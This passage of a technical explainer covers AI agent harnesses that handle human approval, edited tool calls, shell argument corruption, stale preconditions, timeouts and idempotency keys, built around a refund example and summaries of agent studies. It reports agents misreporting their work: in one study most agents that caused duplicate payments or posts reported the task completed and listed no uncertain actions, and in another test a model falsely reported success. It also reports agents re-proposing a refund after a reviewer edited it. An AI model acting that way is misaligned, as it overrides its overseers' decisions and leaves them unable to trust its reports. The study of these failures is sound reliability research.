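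These results are encouraging, but they don't justify letting a model rewrite the call for an approved refund. The model had asked its question in its own words, so there was no stored call, and the test compared each call with the benchmark's intended action instead. The test also didn't include a weekend-long wait or a shortened transcript. If the harness let the model rewrite the call and then required an exact match, it would probably stop many harmless calls over formatting. Dispatching the stored call avoids both the risk of a changed refund and these unnecessary stops.

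In the part of the test without an approval, the reviewers also found six calls that did something narrower or safer than the intended action, and they judged all six not equivalent. The same standard should apply to refunds. A $400 refund may be safer for the retailer than a $480 one, but it isn't what the manager approved, and it would leave the customer $80 short.

A second study in DelegationBench shows how rewriting an approved action depends on what the model can see. Pochampally had accidentally left the message text out of three message-sending tasks, and the models almost always asked again after an approval. Once the prompts included the text, three of five model families carried out the approved action in every valid run, while Claude did so in 10 of 15 runs and GPT-OSS in 6 of 15. In each failure after approval, the model asked again. A stored call already contains the message,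 so the harness can send it even if the text is no longer in the model's context.

### Edited calls

Suppose the manager sees that the customer kept one item worth $80, and she changes the refund from $480 to $400. The harness sends the edited call, and the payment service confirms a $400 refund. The model's original call was for $480, so it may treat the smaller refund as a mistake and propose the $480 refund again. If that call goes through, the customer receives $880 in total.

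LangChain issue 33787 on GitHub reports this failure, in which the agent re-attempts the original tool call after a reviewer edits it. LangChain's documentation warns that large edits may lead the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool several times. LangChain now adds a note to the result of an edited call, telling the model that a human reviewer replaced the original call. Developers can reword the note or turn it off. For the refund, the note should give the reason as well as the change: "The manager approved $400 instead of $480 because the customer kept one item. Do not refund the remaining $80."

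The note works only if the model follows it. As a firmer safeguard, the harness can close the $480 request and treat the edited refund as a new call with its own digest and approval record. If the model proposes $480 again, the approval for $400 won't match that call.

This wouldn't stop the model from proposing the missing $80 separately. If only refunds above $100 need approval, that call would run without anyone seeing it. A limit on the number of refunds per order would block it. *Agenra* keeps such limits separate from approvals, so a call has to pass both checks.

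Models seem to handle a change better when someone tells them about it before they write the call. In Pochampally's second study, some replies approved the action with a modification, such as moving a file to the trash instead of deleting it permanently. On the corrected message-sending tasks, the models carried out the modified action in 73 of 75 runs. Each model family had only 15 runs. The models also wrote the modified calls themselves, so the study doesn't show how they would react to an edit that the harness had already carried out.

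Toolkits also differ in what they let a reviewer change. In Genkit's JavaScript version, restarting a paused tool keeps its original input. The Go version lets an application supply revised input and records the original alongside it. Its standard check accepts these revisions, so developers who don't want them must add server code to reject them. LangGraph can check that an edit has the right fields and types, but that check won't catch an amount changed from 480 to 4800.

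### Changes between the harness and the program

A matching digest shows that the harness still holds the approved call, but the program that carries it out may receive something else. This is a particular risk with shell commands, the text instructions that coding agents use to run programs. Suppose a refund program takes, in order, an order number, an optional voucher code and an amount. The harness sends `refund 4417 "" 480`, with an empty voucher code. If the software in between drops the empty argument, the program reads 480 as the voucher code and finds no amount.

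Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied changes of this kind in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*. They define intent-execution correspondence as a match between the executed action and the action the model's call denotes under the tool's description. They treat the call itself as the intent, so if the model asks for the wrong file and the program opens that file, the call still corresponds.

A command passes through five stages, which Yang and colleagues call hops. The harness packages the call, a wrapper hands it to the shell, the shell interprets it, the operating system passes the arguments to the program, and the program interprets them again. The path corresponds if the receiver at every hop reads the intended action. Repair should start at the first hop where the receiver reads a different action, though fixing that hop can reveal changes at later ones.

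Running thousands of old commands again would have been unsafe, so Yang and colleagues replayed them without executing them. They kept each harness's method of starting a command but replaced the final program with one that reported what it received. They then used the receiver's own parser, the code that interprets the text, to decide whether the action had changed. A plain text comparison wrongly marked 15 of 35 unchanged pairs as changed.

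Yang and colleagues' Windows data consists of 47,828 shell calls from 261 sessions, in which six developers at one company used Claude Code and Codex over 11 weeks. Their main figure, 12.0%, covers only calls to Bash, a common shell, that contained a heredoc (a block of text embedded in a command), a pair of backslashes or at least 1,000 characters. Claude Code's way of starting Bash on Windows changed 902 of these 7,491 calls in the replay. No other Bash call changed, so the 902 make up about 2.8% of all 32,259 Bash calls in the sessions.

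Most of the changes merged pairs of backslashes, and the rest cut the command short. Before the researchers installed a repair, 663 calls with merged backslashes ran, and 535 of them (80.7%) carried out the wrong action without reporting an error. All 11 shortened calls that ran in that period failed with an error. On Linux, Claude Code passes the command directly to the shell as an argument, and the study found no changes to its commands. Some other harnesses altered commands on Linux.

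An approver could not have noticed the silent changes, because the approval screen would have shown the correct command. In another test, 13 models wrote correct commands to save code changes with a message containing quotation marks. Under one Windows method of starting commands, the saved message was correct in only 1 of 39 runs, and the model wrongly reported success in 19 runs.

Errors can also lead an agent to rewrite a command that a person has already approved. In the production sessions, 426 calls failed with a Bash or Python parse error, meaning that the receiver couldn't interpret the text. In 306 of them, the path between the model and the receiver had damaged a valid command, but the error message wrongly identified the model's text as the cause. The agents recovered 162 of these by retrying, which took two to eight steps. If a person had approved the original command, any rewritten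 version would be a new call and would need its own approval.

The proposed repair, INTACT, sends the command through a channel that the faulty hop doesn't interpret, such as a file. If no such channel exists, INTACT refuses the call and reports what didn't run. On the study's benchmark, it recovered 137 of the 173 failures (79.2%) in which the path had changed a call, and none of the 187 failures without a changed call. Yang and colleagues say that permission rules should still judge the original call. The digest should likewise cover the command the manager saw, since the repaired version is only a different way of delivering it.

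A refund tool that accepts named values instead of a shell command avoids most of these problems, but it can still have faults of its own. Yang and colleagues sent 20 values with unusual characters to four tool services of this kind. One service changed at least one value on Windows, and one did so on Linux. A developer can test a refund tool in a similar way by sending it order notes with unusual characters and comparing what it stores with what was sent.

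### Facts that change during the wait

On Saturday, one of the manager's colleagues reads the customer's complaint and refunds order 4417 by hand. On Monday, the stored call still matches its digest and the manager's approval is still valid, but sending the refund would bring the total refunded to $960.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem: a program checks something and then acts after it has changed. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark of 66 agent tasks with this weakness. They reduced the share of runs with the weakness from 12% to 8% by combining rewritten prompts, monitoring for changed data and "tool-fusing", which joins the check and the action in one tool. Research on the problem in agents is sparse. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only *Mind the Gap* and a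 paper on browser agents, which found that web pages can change between an agent's plan and its action.

The facts are more likely to change during a long wait. In the stock-ordering example from *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, the supplier's quote may no longer hold by the time the manager approves the price. The agent can also cause the change itself, because *Agent-First Tool API* lets an agent work on other tasks while an approval is pending. It might alter order 4417 before the manager replies.

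The harness can record preconditions, the facts that must still hold when the call runs. For the refund, the preconditions could be that the customer has returned the goods, the order total is at least $480 and nobody has refunded any of it. The manager should see these facts with the request, since her decision depends on them. On Monday, the harness reads the order again and checks whether they still hold.

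Reading the order first leaves a small gap, because the colleague could issue a refund just after the harness has checked. A conditional write closes it by making the check and the change in one operation. In a database, it could look like this:

```sql
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = 480, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 4417 AND refunded = 0 AND version = 7;
```

If the order is still at version 7 with nothing refunded, the database changes one row. Otherwise it changes none, and the harness detects that the precondition has failed. Web services can offer the same protection through HTTP's `If-Match` header, which carries the version the caller last retrieved. The service rejects the request if the version has changed.

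The condition has to apply wherever people or programs can issue refunds. The database update above reserves the refund in the retailer's records, but the payment service moves the money. If staff can pay customers through the payment service's website without updating the order, the database will still show a refund of zero. The retailer would need to route manual refunds through the same record or have the payment service enforce the limit.

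Developers also have to decide which changes require a new approval. A version check catches every edit to the order, including a corrected phone number, so the manager may get unnecessary requests. Checking only the refunded amount avoids these requests but would miss a note that the customer had returned the wrong item. *Beyond Approved Actions* takes the strict approach, in which a changed state, target or value invalidates the approval.

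Changes during the wait can even affect whether the harness uses the manager's answer. LangChain lets developers write a rule for which calls need approval, and it applies the rule again when the run resumes. Suppose the limit for automatic refunds was $200 on Friday and somebody raises it to $500 over the weekend. A rule that reads the current limit would now exempt the $480 refund, and the tool would run even if the manager had rejected it. LangChain therefore requires the rule to give the same result both times, which the harness can ensure by saving Friday's limit with the call.

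When a precondition fails, retrying the same refund doesn't help, and neither the harness nor the model should adjust the amount under the old approval. Suppose the colleague had refunded only $200 on Saturday. Paying the remaining $280 might be right, or the $200 might have been a full settlement agreed with the customer. The manager considered neither possibility when approving $480. The harness should close the old approval and tell the model that the refund wasn't sent because the order had changed. If the model then proposes $280, that call gets its own digest and goes to the manager with the updated order.

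## Why a timed-out call cannot simply be sent again

The manager approves the refund at 9:10 on Monday, and the harness sends the stored call to the payment service at 9:11:00. It waits 30 seconds and gets no response. Suppose order 4417 came to $1,200, the customer returned part of it, and the payment service accepts several partial refunds on one order. If the first call went through and the harness sent it again, the service would pay a second $480.

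The harness can follow up with a read-back, a query that checks whether an earlier write took effect. Here it would fetch the list of refunds on the order.

| What happened to the request | Answer by 9:11:30 | Refund list at 9:12:00 | Customer's total if the harness sends the call again |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never reached the service | None | Empty | $480 |
| The service paid at 9:11:02, but its answer got lost | None | One refund of $480 | $960 |
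| The service paid at 9:11:02, but the list runs a minute behind | None | Empty | $960 |
| It is still in the service's queue | None | Empty | $960, once the queue clears |

If the refund appears in the list, the harness can stop. If the list is empty, there are three possibilities, and sending the call again is harmless in only one of them. In another, the original request is still in a queue and would become a late commit, a timed-out request that takes effect after the caller has stopped waiting.

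Liu and colleagues score a model's decision after an empty read-back against all three possibilities. They weight the three equally as a scoring convention, not as an estimate of how often each occurs.

### Why checking first is not enough

Li calls two possible outcomes of a write observation-equivalent when the caller can't tell them apart. Outcomes *s* and *s′* are observation-equivalent for the response *o* that the caller received if *o* is equally likely under both, so that P(*o* | *s*) = P(*o* | *s′*), and if every read made before the write's effect becomes visible returns the same result under both. After a timeout, a lost request and a queued request meet this definition.

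Li uses the definition to prove that checking alone can't guarantee exactly one effect when a write has a further effect each time it runs and the service can't recognise repeats. Suppose a recovery policy acts only on what it observes, and always completes the task within a time *T* of the timeout if the original request never ran. Let *λ* be the lag before a read shows a new effect, and *δ* the time the original request takes to run after the timeout. If the original is still in progress at the timeout and *δ* > *T* + *λ*, the policy always creates a duplicate.

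For the refund, the argument runs as follows:

1. The harness stops waiting at 9:11:30. Its policy is to complete the refund within five minutes, and the refund list runs one minute behind. So *T* is five minutes and *λ* is one.
2. If the first request never arrived, only another request can complete the refund. The policy must therefore send one by 9:16:30. Say it reads the list three times, finds it empty and sends the second request at 9:16:00.
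3. Now suppose instead that the first request is in a queue, and the service will pay it at 9:21:00. Then *δ* is nine and a half minutes, more than the six minutes of *T* + *λ*.
4. The list shows no trace of the first request until 9:22:00. Up to 9:16:00 the harness has seen the same timeout and the same empty lists as before, so it again sends the second request.
5. The service pays both requests, and the customer has $960.

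Reading the list 30 times instead of three doesn't help, because every read returns the same empty list. A more capable model would see the same list. Resending at random doesn't help either, because a policy that sends the second request 70% of the time would complete a lost refund 70% of the time but also pay a queued one twice 70% of the time.

The lag lengthens the period in which a retry can cause a second payment. If the service paid the first request at 9:15:30, the list would still be empty at 9:16:00, and the harness would pay again half a minute after the customer had received the money.

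The proof doesn't cover a service that detects a repeated request by its idempotency key, an identifier the caller sends with the request. It also doesn't rule out a policy that sometimes asks a person instead of finishing, or one that relies on a known limit on how long a request can stay in progress.

These exceptions match the rule that Liu and colleagues use for deciding when a retry is justified. Let *W* be the set of all situations that fit what the caller has observed and what the service guarantees. A retry is admissible if the service guarantees that repeating it can't add an effect, or if

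∀*w* ∈ *W*: Terminal(*w*) ∧ EffectFree(*w*).

A retry is supported only if the original request has ended without an effect in every situation that is still possible. A retry that breaks this rule may still turn out well, as when the refund request really was lost. But Liu and colleagues count it as unsupported, because the same decision on the same evidence could have led to a second refund.

An accurate read-back therefore isn't always enough. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a query's authority from its finality. The payment service's ledger has authority, so if it shows no refund at 9:12, nobody has paid one. It lacks finality because a queued request could change the answer at 9:21. To justify a retry, the harness needs a query that also reports pending requests, or a trustworthy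 limit on how long an accepted request can take.

Their recovery controller applies this strictly. It keeps a list of every situation compatible with the evidence and blocks any action that would cause a new violation in even one of them, however unlikely that situation is. It uses probabilities only to choose among the remaining actions. A timeout doesn't show how likely a late payment is, so a retailer would need another source for that probability to calculate the expected loss from retrying a refund. If the chance were known to be 1%, the expected loss would be $4.80, and the retailer might think the controller's rule excessive.

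### How LIMBO tests recovery

Li's sandbox, LIMBO, tests agents in these conditions. Its six simulated services handle social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, database records and software deployments. They differ in how soon, if at all, an agent can check whether a timed-out call went through. Billing lists new charges immediately, the email service's Sent folder can run two minutes behind, and one social platform has no way to list posts.

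The agents work through 12 kinds of task, such as billing several customers and then notifying the finance department. The sandbox attaches a fault to one chosen write. Several of the 12 fault modes produce identical responses. The agent sees the same timeout whether the write never ran, ran but its response was lost, or will run 90 seconds after it was sent. Other modes include a server error after a successful write, a batch that stopped halfway, and redelivery of a single request. An agent can query the services, advance a simulated clock, or ask a simulated operator, who inspects what happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes.

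A ledger inside the sandbox records every effect, including those the agent later reverses. Li grades each episode from this ledger and the final state of the services, without a model as a judge. The study covers 25,930 episodes. All nine models ran in a minimal harness, and some also ran in three production harnesses: Codex CLI, Hermes and GitHub Copilot CLI.

Every study of timeouts discussed here, including Li's, is a preprint. Li used simulated services that follow the documented behaviour of real ones, and promises the code and data only on publication. Li fixed the main hypotheses before the first experiment but added several analyses later, including the tests of waiting and the removal of the "exactly once" instruction, so those results are exploratory. The intervals are wide despite the thousands of episodes, because there are only 12 kinds of task.

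### When agents create duplicates

The main experiment used the tools' original contracts, meaning the guarantees and query functions each tool came with. Under these contracts, only charges and posts to one social platform accept an idempotency key. Li counts six of the nine models as frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

| What happened to the write | What the agent saw | Episodes in which frontier models created a duplicate |
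|---|---|---|
| It ran, but the answer got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| It ran, but the service reported an error | Server error | 8% |
| It ran 90 seconds after the agent sent it | Timeout | 56% |
| It ran twice | Success | 74% |

The 0.5% shows that these models don't treat every timeout as a failure. They usually query the service, find the completed write and move on. They also complete the work when it is safe to do so. Across the models, agents finished 99% of tasks whose write had demonstrably never run, and created duplicates in 0.6%. Two weaker models created duplicates in 18% of episodes with a lost answer and in 47% of those with a misleading server error.

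An agent that checks before retrying can still create a duplicate if the first call commits late. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 published a LinkedIn post and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find its own and published again. It then reported the task as completed, and the original post appeared 90 seconds after the agent had first sent it. In a matching episode, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator instead of publishing again, and the post went out once. The late-commit rate ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

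Some agents waited before resending a write that took effect after the call timed out, but they didn't wait long enough. Suppose an agent makes a call to send an email at 0:00, and the call times out at 0:30. The agent reads that the Sent folder can be two minutes behind, so it waits two minutes and checks the folder at 2:30. The email left at 1:30 but won't show up until 3:30, so the folder looks empty and the agent sends the email again. The agent counted the two minutes from the timeout, but it should have counted from when the email left, which it can't observe.

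Li found 123 late-commit episodes in which the agent waited at least a minute before resending, and every one ended in a duplicate. Almost all involved a query that lagged in this way. The count includes only episodes in which the agent went on to resend, so it doesn't show that waiting made things worse. Of the 84 episodes in which the agent never resent the write, 1% contained a duplicate.

The agent gets no warning of a redelivery, so eight of the nine models had nearly the same rate, 74% or 75%. The remaining quarter of episodes presumably involved writes that a second delivery can't duplicate.

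Li also estimated how much of the variation in duplicates was associated with the model and how much with the tool's contract. When an immediate read-back can show whether the call took effect, the model accounts for 53% of the explained variation. For late commits and redelivery, the contract accounts for 81% and the model for 8%. The choice of harness made little difference, with overall duplicate rates between 26% and 30% in the minimal harness and the three production ones. Replacing the model would therefore help the refund agent if only the responses were lost, but would help much less if requests took effect late.

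A misleading query can be worse than none. In LIMBO, when the write had taken effect despite the fault, frontier models created duplicates in 13% of episodes if the service offered no way to check, 28% if a query showed new effects immediately, and 31% if the query lagged. Without a query, they asked the operator in 87% of cases. But LIMBO has only one platform without a query, and its operator is always truthful when available. The refund manager, by contrast, might look at the same empty list as the agent and tell it to go ahead.

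### Matched timeouts and single decisions

Sun (2026) tested how models respond to timeouts in *Did It Happen?*, a preprint on Research Square. According to Li's summary, Sun wrote 81 software-engineering scenarios in pairs. Both scenarios in a pair had the same timeout, but the action had completed in only one, and the model couldn't see which. Five models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable idempotency key. The scenarios don't cover lagging status queries or partly completed actions.

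That rate is far above the 0.5% for frontier models in LIMBO. The two figures don't conflict, because most of LIMBO's services offer a query, its instructions specify that every action should happen exactly once, and the models differ.

LIMBO contains pairs of the same kind, which Li used to check whether agents could tell if the write had run. After a timeout, agents took the same first action in 87% of the pairs, compared with 82% agreement between two separate runs of an identical episode. The agents therefore had no usable clue about the outcome.

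A model can look more cautious in a single decision than it is over a longer task. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had to choose one action after a timeout, and it left the matter unresolved in all 128 trials. In LIMBO, where it could make up to 40 tool calls, the same model created duplicates in 65% of late-commit episodes. The tasks and settings differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a model that declines to retry at one step can still retry several steps later.

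The order in which a harness lists the options can also affect whether a model retries, which is a problem when a retry could pay a customer twice. Liu and colleagues gave two other OpenAI models a timeout, an empty read-back and four choices. GPT-5.6 Terra chose to retry in 93% of trials and GPT-5.4 in 76%, although nothing made a retry safe. The prompts didn't explain that a read could be out of date or that the original call could still run, so the models weren't breaking a stated rule. Both models retried less often when "retry" was listed first, by 17 to 27 percentage points, though this effect came mainly from two of the four tasks.

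### What the instructions and the final report leave out

Every task in LIMBO ends with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a read-back can settle and from 58% to 71% on late commits, but barely changed on redelivery (74% to 75%). The increase on faults that a read-back can settle came mostly from weaker models (29% to 51%), with a smaller rise among frontier models (4% to 7%). Many real instructions don't mention repeats, so LIMBO's main results may understate the problem.

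Tool descriptions also affect the rate of duplicates. When Li deleted the statements about how far queries lag behind writes, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% on a matched set of episodes. Adding a warning that a write wasn't idempotent didn't reduce duplicates, which were at 24%.

Agents rarely reported the duplicates they had caused. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes had at least one duplicate, and in 90% of them the agent reported the task as completed. In 80% it also listed no actions with uncertain outcomes, although the reporting tool prompted it to list them. In the refund example, the customer would have $960, the agent would send the email about $480, and the manager would read that the job was done. The retailer would have to find the second payment by comparing its own records with the payment service's.

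The agents also showed no sign of taking more care with actions that nobody can undo. They re-sent irreversible writes, such as emails, without checking in 9.6% of episodes, and reversible ones in 6.3%. The difference is too uncertain to show that they were less careful with the irreversible ones.

### Retries that the model never sees

When a network client resends requests automatically, the model doesn't get to decide whether to retry. Li imitated common client settings by resending each request up to three times, with increasing delays, after a timeout, a server error or a busy message. If the payment service had paid the refund at 9:11:02 but its response had been lost, the client would send the refund request again before the harness or the model received an error. The second refund would also go through, and the model would receive one ordinary success response.

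Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%, and the better models lost the most. GPT-6 Sol dropped from 79% to 51% and Claude Opus 5.5 from 77% to 51%, while the weakest of the four models tested dropped from 59% to 48%. The better models' skill at checking after a timeout could not help once the timeouts were hidden from them.

The automatic retries looked like an improvement by other measures. Agents made 6.6 tool calls per episode instead of 8.7, finished in 0.7 simulated minutes instead of 1.7, and almost never needed the operator. A team that tracked only errors and speed would probably keep automatic retries on.

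Li also tested a narrower rule that repeated requests only after two responses, "too many requests" and "service temporarily unavailable". In LIMBO, both mean that the service didn't carry out the request. Under this rule, exactly-once success was the same as with no automatic retries. The refund harness could adopt this rule, provided the payment service documents that those responses always come before any money moves. It should turn off automatic resending after a timeout for every tool that lacks protection against repeats, including in libraries that resend by default.

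### Waiting before the read-back

If the caller knows the longest time a request can stay in progress, which Li writes as *Δ*, it can wait until no late commit is possible and then check. It waits for *Δ* plus the read lag *λ* before reading. Suppose the payment service guarantees that it either pays or discards a refund request within ten minutes of the harness sending it, and the refund list runs one minute behind. The harness sent the refund at 9:11:00, so it reads the list at 9:22:00. If the list is empty, the first request has ended without paying, and the harness can safely send the call again.

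If the second request also times out, it needs its own wait. Zhu and colleagues keep the limit for requests already accepted separate from the limit for later attempts. Otherwise, a controller could treat everything as settled while a newer request was still running.

Li tested this with a wrapper that intercepted any identical repeat, waited out an assumed limit on how late the first request could run, and let the repeat through only if the read-back found nothing. When every late request ran 90 seconds after the agent had sent it, a 60-second wait gave exactly-once success in 43% of episodes, barely above the 39% without a wrapper. A 120-second wait gave 99%. The longer wait raised the average episode length only from 2.9 to 3.8 simulated minutes.

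The results were worse when the delay varied. Li drew delays between 40 seconds and two hours from a distribution in which a delay of one to two minutes is as likely as one to two hours. Li calls this distribution heavy-tailed because most requests finish fairly soon but a substantial minority take very long.

| Assumed limit | Delays within the limit | Exactly-once success | Average episode |
|---|---|---|---|
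| None (immediate read-back) | 0% | 36% | 2.8 minutes |
| 1 minute | 12% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 50% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 62% | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| 1 hour | 82% | 84% | 49.9 minutes |

Success rises with the share of delays that the assumed limit covers. When a delay exceeded the limit, every resend produced a duplicate, and only agents that never tried to resend avoided one. A hypothetical wrapper that was given the time each request would run, information no real client has, reached 99% success in an average of 19.5 minutes because it waited only as long as necessary.

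The 84% depends on Li's choice of distribution. No delay in the experiment exceeded two hours, so waiting two hours plus the read lag would have covered them all. Two more hours would add little to the delay for an agent that has already waited from Friday to Monday for an approval. A harness that can save the run and end the process could even wait until Tuesday. But nothing guarantees that Tuesday is late enough, because few services document a limit on how long a request can stay in progress, and none of LIMBO's tools do. If the true delay has no upper limit, every finite wait leaves some risk.

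Even without a guarantee, a long wait prevents some duplicates because it gives a delayed refund time to appear in the list. An empty list after the wait is stronger evidence that the refund didn't happen, but it isn't proof. The manager should decide whether to pay again, weighing the risk of leaving the customer without a refund against a possible loss of $480.

### Wrappers that check before they retry

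A harness can also take checking out of the model's hands. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, wrap each tool in code that does it automatically. After an ambiguous response, the wrapper pauses and tests whether the intended result is in place. It has three possible findings:

- **True:** the result is there, and the wrapper reports success.
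- **False:** the result isn't there, and the wrapper sends the call again with an idempotency key.
- **Unknown:** the state is inconclusive, and the wrapper checks again if it has attempts left.

The test has to check the whole result. For an invoice, it compares the invoice number and the amount, since a row may exist with some of its fields missing. Someone has to write such a test for every tool.

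Mansoor and colleagues compared the wrapper with an agent that simply retried, using Google's Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated tasks. One task creates a customer account and sends a welcome message, and the other records an invoice. They ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times. At the highest fault level, where 35% of calls timed out after being sent, the wrapper cut duplicates from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task. At the lowest level, it cut them from 20% and 32%, respectively, to zero.

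These reductions overstate how much the wrapper would help a capable agent. The comparison agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to omit idempotency keys, so the study doesn't show what the model would have done without those instructions. In two of the six comparisons, the difference in duplicates also isn't statistically significant at the usual threshold. Li tested four models with a wrapper modelled on theirs. Exactly-once success changed by no more than one percentage point for the three frontier models and rose from 59% to 62% for the weakest model. The frontier models were already checking on their own, and neither they nor the wrapper could detect a request still in progress.

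A further experiment by Mansoor and colleagues separated checking from retrying. On the customer task, blind retries led to about 58% success and 42% duplicates. Checking first and retrying only if necessary led to 72% and 28%. Checking and never retrying did best, with 80% and 20%. Each pair of figures adds up to 100%, so "success" may mean little more than the absence of a duplicate, a measure that favours a wrapper that never retries. The result supports their point that every retry is another chance to create a duplicate, but not the conclusion that harnesses should give up after one attempt.

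The wrapper can also report failure for a call that succeeded. In Mansoor and colleagues' published algorithm, the wrapper returns "failure" if the call's state is still unknown when the attempts run out, without telling the model that the outcome is uncertain. A refund agent that received "failure" for Monday's call would have good reason to propose the refund again, with a new identifier and possibly a new approval request. The wrapper should return "outcome unknown" instead.

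### When a promise to check makes a model less careful

Li's wrapper, called the guard, does more than check before a retry. It attaches idempotency keys where a tool accepts them, checks again once the documented lag has passed, and blocks any repeat it can't verify. It also adds a note for the model to ambiguous results, stating that the outcome is unknown and that the guard will verify before any identical retry. The guard raised exactly-once success from 59% to 76% for the weakest of the four models.

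The guard did harm for GPT-6 Sol under late commits. It reduced the share of episodes in which the model asked the operator from 12% to 3%, and increased the share in which the model checked and then retried from 59% to 88%. Duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. Li explains that the model relied on the promised check and stopped using its own more cautious option. The guard's read-back couldn't detect a request in progress any better than the model's could, so it found nothing and let the second write through.

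The explanation is plausible, but Li didn't test it directly. Li removed the note only for the two models that the guard helped most, and their duplicate rate stayed at 36%. The effect on GPT-6 Sol might come from another part of the guard.

The note's wording is easy to change, and Li suggests stating the uncertainty without promising to resolve it. For the refund, the harness could tell the model: "No answer arrived. The refund may have been paid or may still be in progress. An empty refund list does not rule this out. Do not propose it again." Telling the model not to propose it again isn't enough by itself, so the harness should also hold any new refund on order 4417 until someone settles the first.

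Improving the wrapper helps only up to a point. Li gave one version perfect knowledge of each service's current state, and exactly-once success across the four models was still only 80%. A version that could also see requests in progress reached 87%. Nearly all of that version's remaining duplicates came from redelivery of writes that don't accept a key. The second copy arises after the request has left the caller, so software on the caller's side can't prevent it and the service has to.

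### Leaving the outcome open

A recovery attempt can correctly end with the outcome still unknown. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a separate category from completion and successful reversal. Their controller certifies a task as complete only if the goal holds in every situation the evidence allows, and still holds after any accepted request has finished. If a request has no known time limit, the controller keeps treating it as pending however long it waits, and the task stays uncertified.

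In a test on 37 simulated cases, four recovery policies each certified 28, even though one searched several steps ahead and the others followed simpler rules. All four had a complete list of the ways each service might behave, including every possible delay. A real harness has no such list, so it will probably leave more cases open.

Someone needs to take responsibility for a case that remains unresolved. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a handoff to a person include the exact requests, the known effects, the remaining possibilities, the work still to do and the actions the person may take. For the refund, the manager might receive this message at 9:22: "We sent a $480 refund for order 4417 at 9:11:00 and got no answer. The refund list was empty at 9:12 and at 9:22. The payment service publishes no time limit, so the refund may still go through. We have not emailed the customer. You can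 ask the payment service to trace the request, or wait and check again." The message should not include a button for sending the refund again until the payment service confirms that the first request can no longer go through.

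## Idempotency keys and other ways to make a repeat harmless

A harness that can't determine whether a refund went through can safely resend the request if the payment service detects that it is a repeat. An operation is idempotent if carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. "Pay $480 on order 4417" isn't idempotent, but "Pay refund 7f3c, unless you have already paid it" is. The identifier 7f3c is called an idempotency key.

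### How the key protocol works

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes the arrangement at one large payment company. For the weekend refund it would work like this:

1. Before the first attempt, the harness makes a key for this one refund and saves it with the stored call.
2. It sends the refund with the key in a header named `Idempotency-Key`.
3. The service looks up the key. If the key is new, the service pays the refund and stores the key, the arguments and the result.
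4. If the same key arrives again with the same arguments, the service returns the stored result and pays nothing.
5. If the same key arrives with a different amount, the service returns an error and pays nothing.

The second request may also arrive while the first is still running. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, the service can then return a 409 conflict error, and the caller should wait and retry with the same key. A new key could start a second refund.

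Step 3 is the hardest to build. In *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs*, quoted on the annotation site Hypothesis (2021), the Amazon engineer Malcolm Featonby requires the service to record the key and make the change in one all-or-nothing operation. If the service saved the key but crashed before paying, later attempts would find the key and the customer might never get the money. A crash after paying but before saving the key would cause the next attempt to pay again. A service that runs on many servers also needs a shared store of keys, because the repeat may reach a different server from the original.

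Featonby also discusses how a service should answer a repeated request, and says Amazon prefers a reply with the same meaning as the first one. When a caller repeats a request to start a virtual server, Amazon's service returns the server it started the first time, even if somebody has since shut it down. A service that replied "this refund already exists" would prevent a second payment, but would leave the harness unable to determine whether its own request or someone else's had created the refund.

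Services differ in how current their response to a repeated request is. Amazon's virtual-server service reports the server's present state, while Stripe's API version 1 returns a saved copy of the first response, marked with the header `Idempotent-Replayed: true`. If that first response listed a refund as pending, a later repeat would still list it as pending, so the harness needs a separate query to get the refund's current status.

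Duplicate-request errors also need care, because their meaning varies by service. AWS's *Idempotency and retries*, a guide for developers of resumable programs, advises treating such an error as a success, because it usually means that the first attempt succeeded. That would be wrong for Stripe's 409, which can mean that the first attempt is still running, and for Amazon Pay's `DuplicateIdempotencyKey`, which means that the caller has reused a key with different values. A harness that treated the Amazon Pay error as a success could record a $400 refund as paid when the service had only received a request for $480.

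### The proof that keys are enough

Li proves that an idempotency key removes the problem that makes checking fail. Li assumes that the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original outcome to repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch with the same key where it stopped. Under these assumptions, a caller gets exactly one effect by sending the request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement.

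The argument has two halves. Every copy of the request carries the same key, so at most one of them has an effect. The caller keeps sending until the service acknowledges the request, so at least one does. This covers all five things that could have happened to the first attempt:

- **It never ran.** A later attempt pays the refund.
- **It ran, but the answer got lost.** A later attempt collects the stored result.
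- **It is still in a queue.** One copy pays, and the other has no effect.
- **It stopped partway through a batch.** The repeat does only the remaining work.
- **The transport delivered it twice.** The second copy has no effect.

The caller never has to find out which of the five situations it was in, so a late commit is harmless here, even though it defeats any policy that relies on checking alone.

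Real services don't always meet the proof's assumptions. Version 1 of Stripe's API stores server errors as well as successes. If a refund request fails with error 500 after it has started to run, every repeat under that key returns the same 500 for as long as Stripe keeps the key. The customer isn't paid twice, but the harness never receives the acknowledgement that the second half of the proof depends on. Stripe treats this outcome as indeterminate and tells developers to look for the refund itself before doing anything else. In version 2, a retry makes Stripe finish failed or partly failed work where it can and return an updated response, which is closer to what the proof assumes.

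The proof also requires the service to store the key until the last copy of the request has arrived, and it assumes that the action should happen. If the manager refuses the refund, resending the request with a perfect key would still pay the customer once, when nothing should be paid.

### What agents do when every write accepts a key

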